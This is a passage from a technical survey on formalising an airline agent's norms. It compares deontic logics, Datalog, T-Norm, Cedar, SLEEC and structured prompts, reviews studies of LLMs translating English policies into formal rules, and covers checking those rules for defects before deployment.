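escalate(R)     :- violated(n3, R).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", commas mean "and", and capital letters stand for any value. R is a refund, A the day of approval, P the day of payment and D today's date. The arithmetic is an extension that many Datalog systems offer. The other two norms are short:

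```
violated(n1, B) :- changes_flights(B), cabin(B, basic_economy).
violated(n2, X) :- changes_booking(X), not confirmed(X).
```

B stands for a booking and X for the exact details of a change, so a confirmation of the 9 a.m. flight no longer covers the 11 a.m. flight.

Someone has to run the N3 program every day with the correct date. In Datalog, `not` means the program cannot derive a statement from its facts, so a missing payment record counts as non-payment. If the payment system stopped sending records, every refund older than seven days would soon go to a supervisor. Datalog also has no concept of obligation, so `escalate` is only a name, and the programmer must add another rule to detect that nobody escalated the case.

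The T-Norm model, by contrast, keeps a record of each obligation. Roshankish and Fornara, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, illustrate it with a Milan traffic rule, under which anyone who drives into the restricted zone between 7:30 and 19:30 must pay 5 euros before midnight. An abridged N3 on the same pattern would be:

```
ON ?approval WHERE RefundApproval(?approval)
THEN COMPUTE ?deadline = time of ?approval + 7 days
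     CREATE DeonticRelation(?dr)
     ASSERT debtor(?dr, airline)
ON ?payment BEFORE ?deadline WHERE reason(?payment, ?approval)
THEN ASSERT fulfilled(?dr, ?payment)
ELSE ASSERT violated(?dr, ?deadline)
```

Names with a question mark are variables. When an approval occurs, the program calculates the deadline and creates a deontic relation, which is a record of this one obligation. It marks the record as fulfilled if the airline pays in time and as violated if the deadline passes without payment. A second norm could require escalation to the supervisor when a record is marked as violated. The violation would stay on record even after the supervisor had dealt with the case.

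T-Norm has no keyword for "obligation" or "prohibition". In a prohibition, such as N1 or N2, the line after `THEN` records a violation instead of a fulfilment. Roshankish and Fornara point out that a condition can either trigger a norm or narrow the actions it covers. If owning a basic economy ticket triggered N1, the program would create a prohibition for every such ticket sold. Attaching the condition to the action takes less computation, because the program then checks only the changes that the agent attempts.

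### Chisholm's paradox

Recording violations is harder in standard deontic logic, where O(A) means roughly that A is true in every ideal situation. N1 is written basic_economy → F(change_flights), and N2 is written ¬confirmed → F(change). The logic has no dates, so the first half of N3 is written approved → O(p), where p means "the airline pays within seven days".

Chisholm's puzzle about Jones and his neighbours shows what happens when the logic also has to deal with violations. Let g mean that Jones goes to help and t that he tells the neighbours he is coming:

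1. O(g): he ought to go.
2. O(g → t): it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them.
3. ¬g → O(¬t): if he does not go, he ought not to tell them.
4. ¬g: he does not go.

If Jones goes in every ideal situation, and tells them in every ideal situation in which he goes, then he tells them in every ideal situation. Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O(t). Lines 3 and 4 give O(¬t) by ordinary logic. Axiom D of standard deontic logic rules out O(A) and O(¬A) together, so the four lines produce a contradiction.

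The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses several quick repairs, using a similar story about a broken promise. Writing line 2 as g → O(t) removes the contradiction, but line 2 then follows from line 4, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Writing line 3 as O(¬g → ¬t) makes it follow from line 1. Either way, the four statements are no longer independent. Giving up axiom D leaves Jones obliged both to tell and not to tell, and in logics of this type one such conflict makes everything obligatory.

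N3 has no counterpart to line 2. It consists of O(p) and ¬p → O(s), where s means "the case goes to a supervisor". If the refund is late, no contradiction follows, but the logic gives O(p ∧ s), which means that the airline ought to pay on time and also send the case to a supervisor for not having paid on time. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity. An agent that tried to satisfy the combined obligation would refer on-time refunds to supervisors. If the airline then added the sensible norm O(p → ¬s) to prevent such referrals, a full contradiction would follow.

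One solution is to build the condition into the operator, so that O(B/A) means that B is obligatory given A. N3, with the added norm, becomes O(p/⊤), O(¬s/p) and O(s/¬p), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. The logic must then specify when a conditional obligation turns into a plain one. In a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, this depends on what is already settled. If the airline has firmly decided not to pay on time, it *ideally* ought to pay on time without involving a supervisor, but it *actually* ought to involve one.

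The encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which of the two obligations should guide action. It suggests that the obligations differ instead in when they are in force. In N3, one duty runs until the seventh day and the other begins afterwards, so a language with dates can avoid the clash. Dates do not help with every norm of this type. If an airline bans dogs from the cabin but requires any dog in the cabin to be in a carrier, both norms apply at the same time.

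Defeasible deontic logics, in which norms can have exceptions, also distinguish between permitted violations and exceptions. Suppose the airline lets customers change a basic economy flight that it has cancelled. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes both readings of such a case. Either the change still violates N1 but is permitted, or the cancellation is an exception and N1 does not apply. The airline presumably wants the exception, which is written (not cancelled) → F(change_flights), where "not cancelled" means that the program cannot establish that the airline cancelled the flight.

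A late refund violates N3, so it should not be formalised as an exception. If N3 were written as "pay within seven days unless the refund is late", lateness would cancel the duty to pay on time. Some defeasible logics have a separate operator, ⊗, for remedies. In these logics, p ⊗ s makes payment obligatory and, if the airline fails to pay on time, makes escalation obligatory, while the failure still counts as a violation.

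### Naming who owes what to whom

O(p) doesn't identify who must pay or who may complain. A directed norm names both parties. Researchers on multi-agent systems often write commitments as C(debtor, creditor, condition, content), which gives two for N3:

- C(airline, customer, refund approved, refund paid within seven days)
- C(airline, customer, refund late, supervisor has the case)

Prohibitions can have the same four parts. N1 would be F(agent, airline, basic economy, change flights), and N2 would be F(agent, customer, details unconfirmed, change booking). Naming the parties shows who can waive a norm. The airline could waive N1 for a stranded passenger but could not waive N2 on a customer's behalf. T-Norm records have a property for the debtor, but Roshankish and Fornara mention none for the creditor.

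In the seminar report *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2012), Amit Chopra argues that software specifications usually describe one centrally controlled machine, and that this does not suit independent parties such as a bank and its customers. In his account, each party keeps its own view of the commitments. Deadlines such as "within seven days" have to be written in another language, because the four parts of the commitment notation record only who owes what to whom and under which condition.

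### Comparing the families

The same seminar report lists the trade-off between expressive power and the computation required among the main challenges for norm languages. In the table, "decidable" means that a program can always determine in finite time whether a set of norms is consistent.

| Family | Expressiveness | Decidable | Cost of evaluation | Available analysis | Readability for non-specialists |
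|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | N1, N2; N3 without dates and with odd results | Yes | High in the worst case | Consistency, consequences | Low |
| Defeasible deontic logic | As above, plus exceptions and, in some versions, remedies | Usually | Low for simple versions | Consequences, conflicts | Low |
| Temporal logic | N1, N2; N3 with time limits | Yes for LTL; only some metric versions | Low per step | Consistency, checking a model of the agent | Low |
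| Datalog | All three, given a clock | Not for all questions, but evaluation finishes | Low | Queries, reasons for a verdict | Medium |
| T-Norm | All three, with a record of violations | Depends on the rules used | Grows with the number of records | Monitoring | Low |
| Cedar | N1, N2 | Yes | Very low | Comparison of policies | Medium |
| AgentSpec | N1, N2 | No guarantee, because conditions are Python code | Milliseconds, plus the conditions | Little | High for rules, low for conditions |
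| SLEEC | All three, with time limits | Yes if times and values have limits | Low | Conflicts, redundancy, gaps | High |
| Directed norms | Adds the parties | Depends on the language inside | Depends on the language inside | Who owes what | Medium |

Most of the readability ratings are estimates based on how the notation looks, but there is some evidence for SLEEC's. In Feng and colleagues' nine case studies, eight people with and without technical training wrote 233 rules. However, the rules are easier to read than the checking software's reports about them. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes an existing tool that translates SLEEC into a mathematical notation for timed processes, and non-technical users find its counterexamples difficult to interpret.

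The airline could use more than one language. Cedar or AgentSpec would be enough for N1 and N2, where a program has to decide whether a call may run. SLEEC or T-Norm would suit N3. The main risk of combining them is that a word such as "approved" could mean different things in the two rule sets.

### What a norm language adds to ordinary code

A programmer could also enforce N1 with one line at the start of the booking function that refuses the request if the cabin is basic economy and the flights differ. This guard code gives the same verdict as the Cedar policy, and the airline's staff already know the programming language.

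A declarative rule states the condition for a violation, and a separate program applies it. Programs can therefore use the same rule to block a call, search old traces for violations and help explain a refusal to a customer. With the curtain formula, for example, a program can derive that the robot must open the curtains, and it can also establish that a duty does not follow in a given case. Guard code does only one of these jobs, and each of the others needs more code that someone must keep consistent with it.

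Limited languages also make stronger analysis possible. No program can decide, for every pair of ordinary programs, whether the two always give the same answer. Tools can decide this for Cedar policies, partly because Cedar has no loops. AgentSpec loses part of this advantage because its conditions are Python code. An analyst can see that two rules have the same trigger, but has to read the code to learn whether their conditions overlap.

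Keeping the norms in one place also helps. If N2 applies to six functions, it needs six guards, which can become inconsistent as programmers edit them. But a norm language needs an evaluator, which may have bugs of its own, and the airline still needs ordinary code to supply the facts. Guard code is probably the better choice for two or three stable norms about single calls. The case for a norm language is stronger when the norms change often, interact with each other, or must be convincing to someone outside the company.

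### Controlled English and structured prompts

Some notations are designed to look like English. SLEEC is close to a controlled natural language, and Logical English, another language on Sileno and Marino's list, belongs to the same tradition. The dispute about "unless" shows that the natural reading of a word can differ from its formal one. Spelling out each case is safer but reads less like English.

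Structured prompts organize ordinary English into an outline. *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) proposes that prompts for long interactions should describe a finite state machine, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. The name stands for the seven elements that a prompt's author must specify: final states, agents, states, triggers, roles, initial state and constraints. For N2, the states could be "collecting details", "awaiting confirmation" and "confirmed". The customer's "yes" would trigger the move to "confirmed", and a constraint would forbid changing the booking in any other state.

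Jin tested how explicit such a prompt should be, using a maths tutor for kindergarten children. The tutor asks an easy or hard question, marks the answer, and offers "MORE" at the same level or a "CHANGE" of level. The four prompt versions ranged from L1, a short description, to L4, which had numbered steps, instructions to wait, words such as "MUST" and a list of critical rules. Three models each ran every version 20 times on a fixed script of 21 turns, 240 runs in total. The score is the share of turns completed before the first mistake.

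| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4-14.7B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Jin concludes that each model has its own best level of formality. However, ChatGPT-5's score dropped sharply at L4 because the model rejected the scripted pupil's lower-case "more" when the prompt prescribed "MORE". Only L4 tells the tutor to reject any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE". A run that fails at the first "more" scores 6 out of 21, or 0.29. The model arguably followed the text more literally than Jin intended, and the prompt had no constitutive norm to settle whether "more" counts as "MORE".

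The four versions also differ in content. L1 never tells the tutor to mark the answer, and only L4 explains what to do with an invalid command, although the script tests both at every level. The scores therefore mix the effects of formality and missing instructions. Jin acknowledges that the study covers a single interaction and that the scoring was manual.

FASTRIC helps with checking because an auditor can compare a trace with the state machine. It does not make the prompt formal in the sense used here, since three models carried out the same text differently. An airline could use it to word N2 clearly for the agent and still have a separate program check the confirmation. It would not help with N3, which continues after the agent's conversation ends.

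### Which notation language models handle best

If a language model is to write the formal norms, the best notation for the airline may be one that the model handles well. Sileno and Marino call this modelling fitness, meaning how accessible a notation is to a particular modeller for a particular task. They expect language models to handle some notations better than others, much as a Java programmer finds some programming languages easier to learn than others. Their working hypotheses are that models do better with notations that are common in their training data and with notations whose terms correspond directly to ordinary words.

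Their 2025 experiment compared two notations, ODRL and DCPL. ODRL is an international web standard for permissions, prohibitions and duties concerning digital content. DCPL, which Sileno helped design, is a more general notation for norms. Neither has a dedicated solver for answering questions about a norm, so the researchers used a "mirroring" test. A model translated an English scenario into the notation, back into English, and then into the notation again.

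They compared the two English texts with a program that scores similarity of meaning. To compare the two formal versions, they multiplied four scores, which measured whether the items matched, had the same structure, contained the same types of data and had the same content. The test used 48 simple scenarios and four models. These are the average scores when the prompt contained both the notation's schema (a description of its permitted structure) and worked examples:

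| Model | English similarity, DCPL | English similarity, ODRL | Formal match, DCPL | Formal match, ODRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

DCPL preserved the English better than ODRL with every model. The formal results were less clear, partly because scores varied widely between scenarios. ODRL versions nearly always had the same structure after the round trip, but often had different content. ODRL's lower English scores don't fit the hypothesis about training data very well if ODRL, as a web standard, is more common than DCPL, which seems likely. ODRL is a notation for digital content, so it may lack suitable terms for other kinds of norm.

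Sileno and Marino also varied the prompt for GPT-5-mini. Adding only the schema to a prompt with neither schema nor examples raised the formal match by 0.30 for DCPL and 0.41 for ODRL, but lowered English similarity by 0.04 and 0.20, respectively. Adding only examples raised DCPL's English similarity by 0.05 but lowered its formal match by 0.30. The researchers see a possible trade-off between consistent formal output and faithful English.

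A translation can score well on the round trip and still be wrong. If a model turned N2 into a customer's duty to confirm, the text translated back into English would still mention customers, confirmation and bookings, so it could score well. Sileno and Marino call their results preliminary, and they did not test temporal logic, Datalog, Cedar or SLEEC. Roshankish and Fornara point out that ODRL has no formal semantics, so a program cannot check compliance with an ODRL policy until someone defines that semantics. For now, an airline has better reason to choose a language that can express N3 than one that a model writes easily.

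## Translating natural language norms into formal ones

Whichever formal language the airline chooses, someone has to translate its English policy into that language. Human experts do this slowly. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports from large projects that an experienced legal coder gets through four or five pages a day. Language models are much faster, but their speed is useless without translation fidelity, the degree to which a formal norm means what its English source means. Recent systems mostly follow the same procedure of splitting the text into clauses, fixing a vocabulary, generating candidate rules, and then criticising and repairing them. Some also ask a person to confirm the meaning.

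### Splitting the text into clauses

The clause behind N2 requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain a "yes". A translator has to link these two requirements, because separate rules would let a "yes" to one change authorize another.

Horner and colleagues had a similar problem with the Australian code that protects telecommunications customers, whose articles can run to five pages. The models left things out when the pieces of text were too long, and kept giving new names to facts they had already named when the pieces were too short. Cross-references caused errors at any length. For example, one clause lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a fact for compliance with each of those clauses but never used these facts when translating the clauses themselves, so nothing could make the facts true and that part of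 the rule never applied.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCedar, a system that translates access rules into Cedar. The system uses ordinary code to split the document at headings, blank lines and sentence ends, and to give each sentence a tag. Every later piece of the translation cites the tags of the sentences it came from, so a reader can look up why a rule exists.

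### Fixing the vocabulary

The next step is to list the facts and actions that the rules may mention. Many mistakes made at this step become permanent. In Vatsa and colleagues' running example, a musician shares an album online, and one sentence allows band members to download any track. A model could give each user a text field for their role and test whether it contains "band member", but then members of any band could download the album. In the actual run, the model linked each track to its album, the album to its band and the band to its members, which limits downloads to the right band. Cedar accepts both versions, and no later check can detect the error in the first, because every later check uses the same vocabulary.

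For N2, the vocabulary determines how many changes one confirmation can cover. Suppose a customer wants to move a flight and add a bag. The agent lists both changes, the customer says "yes" once, and the agent makes two calls. The wording of N2 is compatible with at least three rules, each of which blocks a change unless its condition is true:

| Reading of N2 | Condition in Cedar | Both changes listed, one "yes" | Only the flight listed, bag added anyway |
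|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" per change | `context.confirmed_changes == [context.change]` | Blocks both | Blocks the bag |
| One "yes" per list | `context.confirmed_changes.contains(context.change)` | Allows both | Blocks the bag |
| One "yes" per conversation | `context.said_yes` | Allows both | Allows both |

Here `change` stands for the exact details of the call, and `confirmed_changes` is the set of changes in the last list to which the customer said "yes". The airline would surely reject the third reading, but either of the others is reasonable. If the vocabulary contained only `said_yes`, a rule could express only the third reading, though nobody would have chosen it deliberately. The fact `details_confirmed`, which earlier versions of N2 used, also hides the choice, because whoever programs that fact decides which reading applies.

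### Generating candidate rules

The simplest method is to give a model the text and ask for the formal rules. Horner and colleagues did this with three worked examples and step-by-step instructions to define the facts, build the if-then structure, identify the obligations and permissions, and write the rules.

Before writing the policy, AutoCedar has a model draw up an intent map, which records what each sentence applies to. In the album example, "The producer may also download any track" could add a second way to qualify for downloading, or it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer qualifies. The map has to record one of these readings. The sentence that bans downloads of tracks under embargo restricts every way to qualify. N2 is the same kind of restriction and should apply to every function that changes a booking. If the map attached it only to flight changes, the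 agent could add bags without asking.

The model then writes one small Cedar condition per sentence. Once a reviewer has approved the map and the conditions, ordinary code combines them into two limits for each action. The floor L is the set of requests that the final policy must allow, and the ceiling U is the largest set that it may allow. A policy that allows the set P is acceptable if

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

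If the document lists every case in which an action is allowed, L and U are the same. Otherwise, the policy may allow or deny the requests between them. When the text does not settle whether a list is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer for an answer. The model writes the policy only after these steps, when most of the translation has already been done in the map and the small conditions. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that simply joining the floors would produce a policy that passes.

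In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) have far less time to prepare. Their in-car assistant receives its policy with the conversation, and a model compiles the text into rules at the first turn. The system stores the result, so it translates each policy text only once. Each rule gets one of seven types, such as prohibition or confirmation, and a list of the tools that trigger it. A second pass tries to convert the rules that depend on the car's state into executable form. For example, the policy requires the assistant to close all windows that are more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The executable version names the tool that reads the window positions, the fields to check, the comparison (> 20) and the call that closes a window. If the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100% and the rear windows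 0% and 10%, the program works out that the assistant must close the first two.

N2 would become a confirmation rule. For such rules, the program searches the conversation for a question about the intended action that the user answered with "yes". The description of this check does not specify whether one "yes" can cover several calls.

### Criticism and repair

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) pairs a generator with two critics. The generator, Gemini 3 Pro, writes Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy documents. The hard critic is ordinary software that checks for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The soft critic is a language model that compares the rules with the English text and scores them against a list of criteria. The generator then uses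 the feedback from both critics to try again.

AutoCedar's feedback also indicates whether the policy is too permissive or too strict. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from the album policy, Cedar's analysis software produced a request that the policy wrongly allowed, in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. The model would then receive this request with an instruction to tighten the policy. If a policy denies a request it must allow, the instruction is to loosen it. On 100 tasks with a fixed target, GPT-5.5 reached the target in 85 with one attempt and only the vocabulary and the description. It reached 94 with repeated attempts and Cedar's own error messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's feedback. These figures measure how well the model repairs a policy when someone has already defined what is correct.

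A hard critic would reject a version of N2 that used an unknown fact or blocked every change. It would accept all three conditions in the table above, since each is well-formed, allows some changes and blocks others. A soft critic might also accept all three, because the English is compatible with all of them.

If the arguments of a required call do not fit the tool, the in-car system instead drops the executable version of the rule and keeps the rule as advice. This prevents invalid calls, but a translation failure can then turn a binding norm into a suggestion without anyone at the manufacturer knowing.

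### Confirmation by a person

AutoCedar can show a human reviewer each condition in plain English next to its source sentence. The reviewer approves or rejects these small pieces and never has to judge the whole policy. For N2, the airline's policy manager would have to choose a reading. If the manager wants one "yes" per list, the result is

```
forbid (principal, action in Action::"change_booking", resource)
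unless { context.confirmed_changes.contains(context.change) };
```

where `change_booking` is a group containing every function that changes a booking. If the manager later decides that each change needs its own "yes", AutoCedar withdraws approval only from the conditions concerned, retranslates their source sentences and checks a new policy against the updated target. The other approvals remain.

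### Well-formed output and correct meaning

Dantas and colleagues report that leading models produce well-formed temporal logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but that many of these formulas have the wrong meaning. They cite three translation systems in support (NL2LTL, NL2Spec and a method called hierarchical semantic decomposition) but don't say what percentage of the formulas have the right meaning.

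Dantas and colleagues take their figures for correct meaning from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into the planning language PDDL. Without worked examples, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its output was equivalent to the reference solution. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. Their list of open problems puts the 90% and the PDDL figures in the same sentence, so readers could easily assume that the figures describe the same task.

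A planning problem consists of a starting state and a goal, so it is quite different from a norm. The three temporal logic systems are also only loosely related to agents. Three of the survey's authors rescreened the literature, and all of them judged that these papers fell outside the survey's criteria because no agent in them produces a plan. The gap between form and meaning is therefore well documented for an older model on one planning benchmark. It is plausible for temporal logic, but the survey does not show how large it is.

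### How faithful the translations are

Vatsa and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how accurately access rules can be translated. They built 200 structured specifications from 43 fields of application, used ordinary code to turn each into a reference policy, and had a language model rewrite each specification as an English requirement. They then translated the English back into Cedar in two ways, with AutoCedar and by directly prompting the same model, GPT-6-Luna. A translation counted as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar was correct in 178 cases (89.0%) and direct prompting in 132 (66.0%).

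Three of AutoCedar's runs did not finish. The other 19 failures passed AutoCedar's own checks because the approved target was wrong. In 17 of them, the target required the policy to allow something that the reference denied. This is probably the worse kind of error for an airline, since customers will complain when the agent wrongly refuses a change but may never notice when it makes one without permission.

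The 89% is probably optimistic for a real policy, because the English came from a precise specification, which made it more explicit than most company documents, and because both methods received the reference vocabulary. The researchers have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

A second experiment used existing requirements for course registration, conference management and healthcare software, and each method had to create its own vocabulary. The researchers tested the results on 316 access requests with known answers.

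| Method | Requests the vocabulary could express | Correct decisions among these |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar | 270 | 268 |
| Direct generation | 253 | 109 |

Almost all of direct generation's errors (138 of 144) were in healthcare. Its vocabulary there had such broad actions and generic resources that it could express more requests than AutoCedar's but could not distinguish requests that needed different answers. On the other two collections, direct generation decided 58 of 64 expressible requests correctly, so poor vocabulary caused far more errors than poor rules.

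Legal text is harder to translate. Horner and colleagues used language models to translate 22 passages on complaint handling into defeasible deontic logic and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. One of the best results came from GPT-4o after one round of extra training on 44 other passages. It produced 45 rules, of which 41 had the same conclusion as an expert rule and 36 also had the same conditions. These 36 full matches made up 80% of its rules and covered 69% of the expert set. Without the extra training, GPT-4o produced 47 rules, of which 42 had a matching conclusion and 32 matched fully. The models always chose correctly between obligation, prohibition and permission in this comparison, but they had more trouble with the conditions under which a duty applies. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

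Two other studies report results that are easy to mistake for evidence of a faithful translation. In one, Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had written enforcement code by hand for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues report that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy than that code does, but don't give the number. When they replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. A policy that banned writing would have blocked all 259, so the block rate doesn't show whether the translation is faithful or too strict. A rule requiring confirmation before any write, the medical counterpart of N2, fired 416 times across all the replayed runs. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

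Bouchekir and colleagues measured how many tasks their assistant completed in a competition with 30 hidden tasks. It succeeded on all three tries in 53.3% of tasks, one task more than the organisers' baseline (50.0%), and at least once in 80.0%, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. It also used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline. Nobody compared the compiled rules with the policy text, so these scores don't show whether a failure came from a wrong rule or from a mistake by the agent.

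### Translation errors and their signs

A reviewer who knows the common errors can look for each in a different place.

| Error | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted clause | N2 requires a "yes" but no list of details | Part of the source text has no formal counterpart |
| Invented rule | Changes above $500 need two confirmations | A rule or fact has no source sentence |
| Reversed polarity | N2 blocks confirmed changes and allows the rest | The simplest test case gets the wrong verdict |
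| Wrong scope | N2 covers flights but not baggage | The verdict is right for one action and wrong for a similar one |
| Lost exception | N1 also blocks cabin changes | The program blocks calls that the text allows, or "unless" or "except" has no counterpart |

Horner and colleagues found several of these errors in their models' output. One passage forbids a supplier to close a complaint unless the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain clauses. A model translated the permissions to close the complaint but omitted the prohibition. The omission is easy to overlook because every rule the model did write was correct, but the permissions have no effect if nothing forbids closing the complaint. Another output invented a permission to close the complaint after informing the consumer of a resolution. An early version of the prompt led to a related polarity error, in which the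 consumer's consent obliged the supplier to close the complaint. This error shows up as a violation in a case where the supplier was allowed to wait.

Joining conditions with "and" when the text means "or" is a scope error. If the complaint rule required both consent and compliance with the other clauses, it would still give the right verdict when both conditions held or neither did. Only a test case in which exactly one held would expose the mistake.

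Experts make such errors too. The telecommunications code requires suppliers to explain their priorities to consumers who are unhappy with the timeframe and to those who ask for urgent treatment. The expert rules cover only the first group. Some models covered both groups, and the scoring counted the additional rules as mistakes. A worked example in the prompt is also questionable. The code forbids disclosing personal information "except as required to manage a Complaint with the TIO", the industry's ombudsman. The example makes disclosure obligatory whenever the ombudsman requests it, although an exception to a prohibition normally creates only a permission.

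### Remedies

A closed vocabulary is a fixed list of facts and actions, and a program rejects any rule that uses other terms. NOMOS uses one, and *Doc2Spec* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on seven documents with rules for software libraries and digital tokens. A model went through the rules one at a time, adding a term only when the existing ones could not express the rule, and then translated all the rules with the finished list. On average, 71% of the resulting rules were correct, against 44% without the list, and the share of source rules translated correctly rose from 63% to 74%. On a set of token programs with known violations, the rules found 120 violations and raised 51 false alarms, compared with 92 violations and 343 false alarms without the list.

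Horner and colleagues got the opposite result when they gave models the fact names from earlier passages and asked them to reuse these. The models often reused names where they did not fit, and they hallucinated more. The two studies differ in subject and method. Xia and colleagues' terms specify what kinds of object they apply to, and a parser rejects malformed rules, whereas Horner and colleagues only asked the models to reuse the names. Horner and colleagues' texts were also more complicated. Even with a closed list, a model can choose the wrong term. An airline agent has few enough functions that staff could write the list themselves. This is probably worth the effort, since 98% of the rules were correct when models used a vocabulary and grammar that experts had written for three of Xia and colleagues' documents.

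Voting means generating several translations and keeping the most common one. None of these studies tests it on complete rules. Bouchekir and colleagues can use a vote to choose the agent's next action, and Xia and colleagues have a model judge twice whether a sentence is a rule. Voting should reduce random errors, which Horner and colleagues saw even with settings meant to make output repeatable. It would not help if most candidates shared a misreading. For N2, four versions with one "yes" per conversation would outvote a single better one. Disagreement between candidates is more useful than the winning translation, because Cedar's analysis software can compare two candidates and produce a request that one allows and the other denies, such as the added bag. The airline can then decide whether to allow that request.

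Translating a rule back into prose lets the norm's author check it without reading Cedar. This has the same weakness as Sileno and Marino's mirroring test, because a model could render all three versions of N2 as "the customer must confirm before the agent changes a booking", and the author would approve any of them. The model should therefore be given only the formula, not the original norm, and should describe what each fact covers. Vatsa and colleagues did not separately measure how much AutoCedar's plain English versions help.

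Test cases are probably the best remedy for N2. The manager can read "The agent lists a flight change and a bag, the customer says yes once, and the agent makes both changes" and say whether that is allowed. There is some evidence that people can judge policies this way. Vatsa and colleagues gave 14 people specific access requests with excerpts from two anonymous policies, and asked which policy handled each request better. The participants chose AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 answers. Because they were comparing two policies, the study does not show how often a person would notice an error in just one.

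Test cases can also uncover questions that nobody thought of during translation. Suppose the customer confirms one extra bag and the agent adds it twice. The rule that the manager approved allows this, because the change is still in the set of confirmed changes after the first call. The stricter version with one "yes" per change allows it for the same reason. To prevent this, the airline would have to remove each change from the set once the agent has made it. But test cases cover only the situations that someone, or some program, has included.

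### Whether translation only moves the ambiguity

A sceptic can object that translating a norm into a formal language doesn't remove its ambiguity. N2 was unclear about what a confirmation covers, and the formal version is clear only because someone chose one reading. It is still unclear whether "fine, whatever" counts as a "yes". The formula may even make things worse by making a debatable choice look settled.

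Experience with legal texts supports this. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. When they worked independently, about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%, but they still read the law differently. A formal version of a statute is therefore one of several possible readings. Horner and colleagues add that in some legal systems only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and only of disputed provisions.

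An airline wrote its own policy, so it can decide what the policy means. Translating the policy into a formal language raises questions about its meaning before the agent acts. A manager can then answer each question once and record the decision, instead of learning of the problem when a customer disputes a baggage fee.

This reply works only if someone sees the choice. In one of AutoCedar's modes, a person can judge whether a list is complete, but in the other a second language model does. The in-car system compiles its policy during the conversation and consults no one, so the model resolves any ambiguity without the manufacturer or the driver knowing. The assistant did worst on tasks with ambiguous requests, succeeding on all three tries in 40% of cases. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check whether the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have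 asked.

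## Checking formal norms before they take effect

A set of formal norms can fail even if a manager has approved every rule as a correct translation. The English policy may contradict itself, or two rules that make sense separately may block each other. An employee will probably question an absurd instruction, but a program that allows or blocks tool calls applies its rules exactly as written, so the airline needs to find such defects before it switches the program on.

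### Five kinds of defect

| Defect | Airline example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | N1 forbids changing a basic economy flight, and another rule requires the agent to rebook any passenger whose flight the airline cancels | Solver |
| Redundancy | Another rule forbids moving a basic economy flight to a different day, which N1 already covers | Solver |
| A rule that never fires | "Vouchers are not valid for basic economy and business tickets" becomes a prohibition for tickets whose cabin is both at once | Solver |
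| A rule that can never be satisfied | The agent must authenticate the customer before any change but has no function for doing so | Set operations |
| A rule that blocks the action needed to satisfy it | The agent may call no function until it has looked up the reservation, which itself takes a function call | Set operations |

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, or proves that none exist. To test for the contradiction, it searches for a booking that satisfies basic_economy ∧ cancelled_by_airline, and finds one. To test for redundancy, it searches for a change that the second rule forbids and N1 allows. There isn't one, so the second rule adds nothing. No ticket satisfies the voucher rule's condition, so that rule never applies.

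A redundant rule can cause harm when the norms are later changed. If the airline deletes N1 to let basic economy passengers change flights, the forgotten second rule will still stop them from changing the day. A prohibition that never takes effect does harm immediately, because the agent accepts every voucher and nobody sees an error.

The last two defects depend on what the agent can do. To find them, a program needs a list of the agent's functions and a table of the facts each function can make true. It can then check whether any available function establishes the fact "customer authenticated", and whether the rule also blocks that function. These checks only require comparing sets of names.

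Set operations can find contradictions and duplicates if every condition is a single name. Conditions that combine numbers with "and" and "or" generally need a solver. Complete checks are harder in richer languages. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use Datalog policies and list checks for contradiction and redundancy among those that can run before deployment. They add that these checks are not always complete for fully recursive policies, whose rules can refer to themselves.

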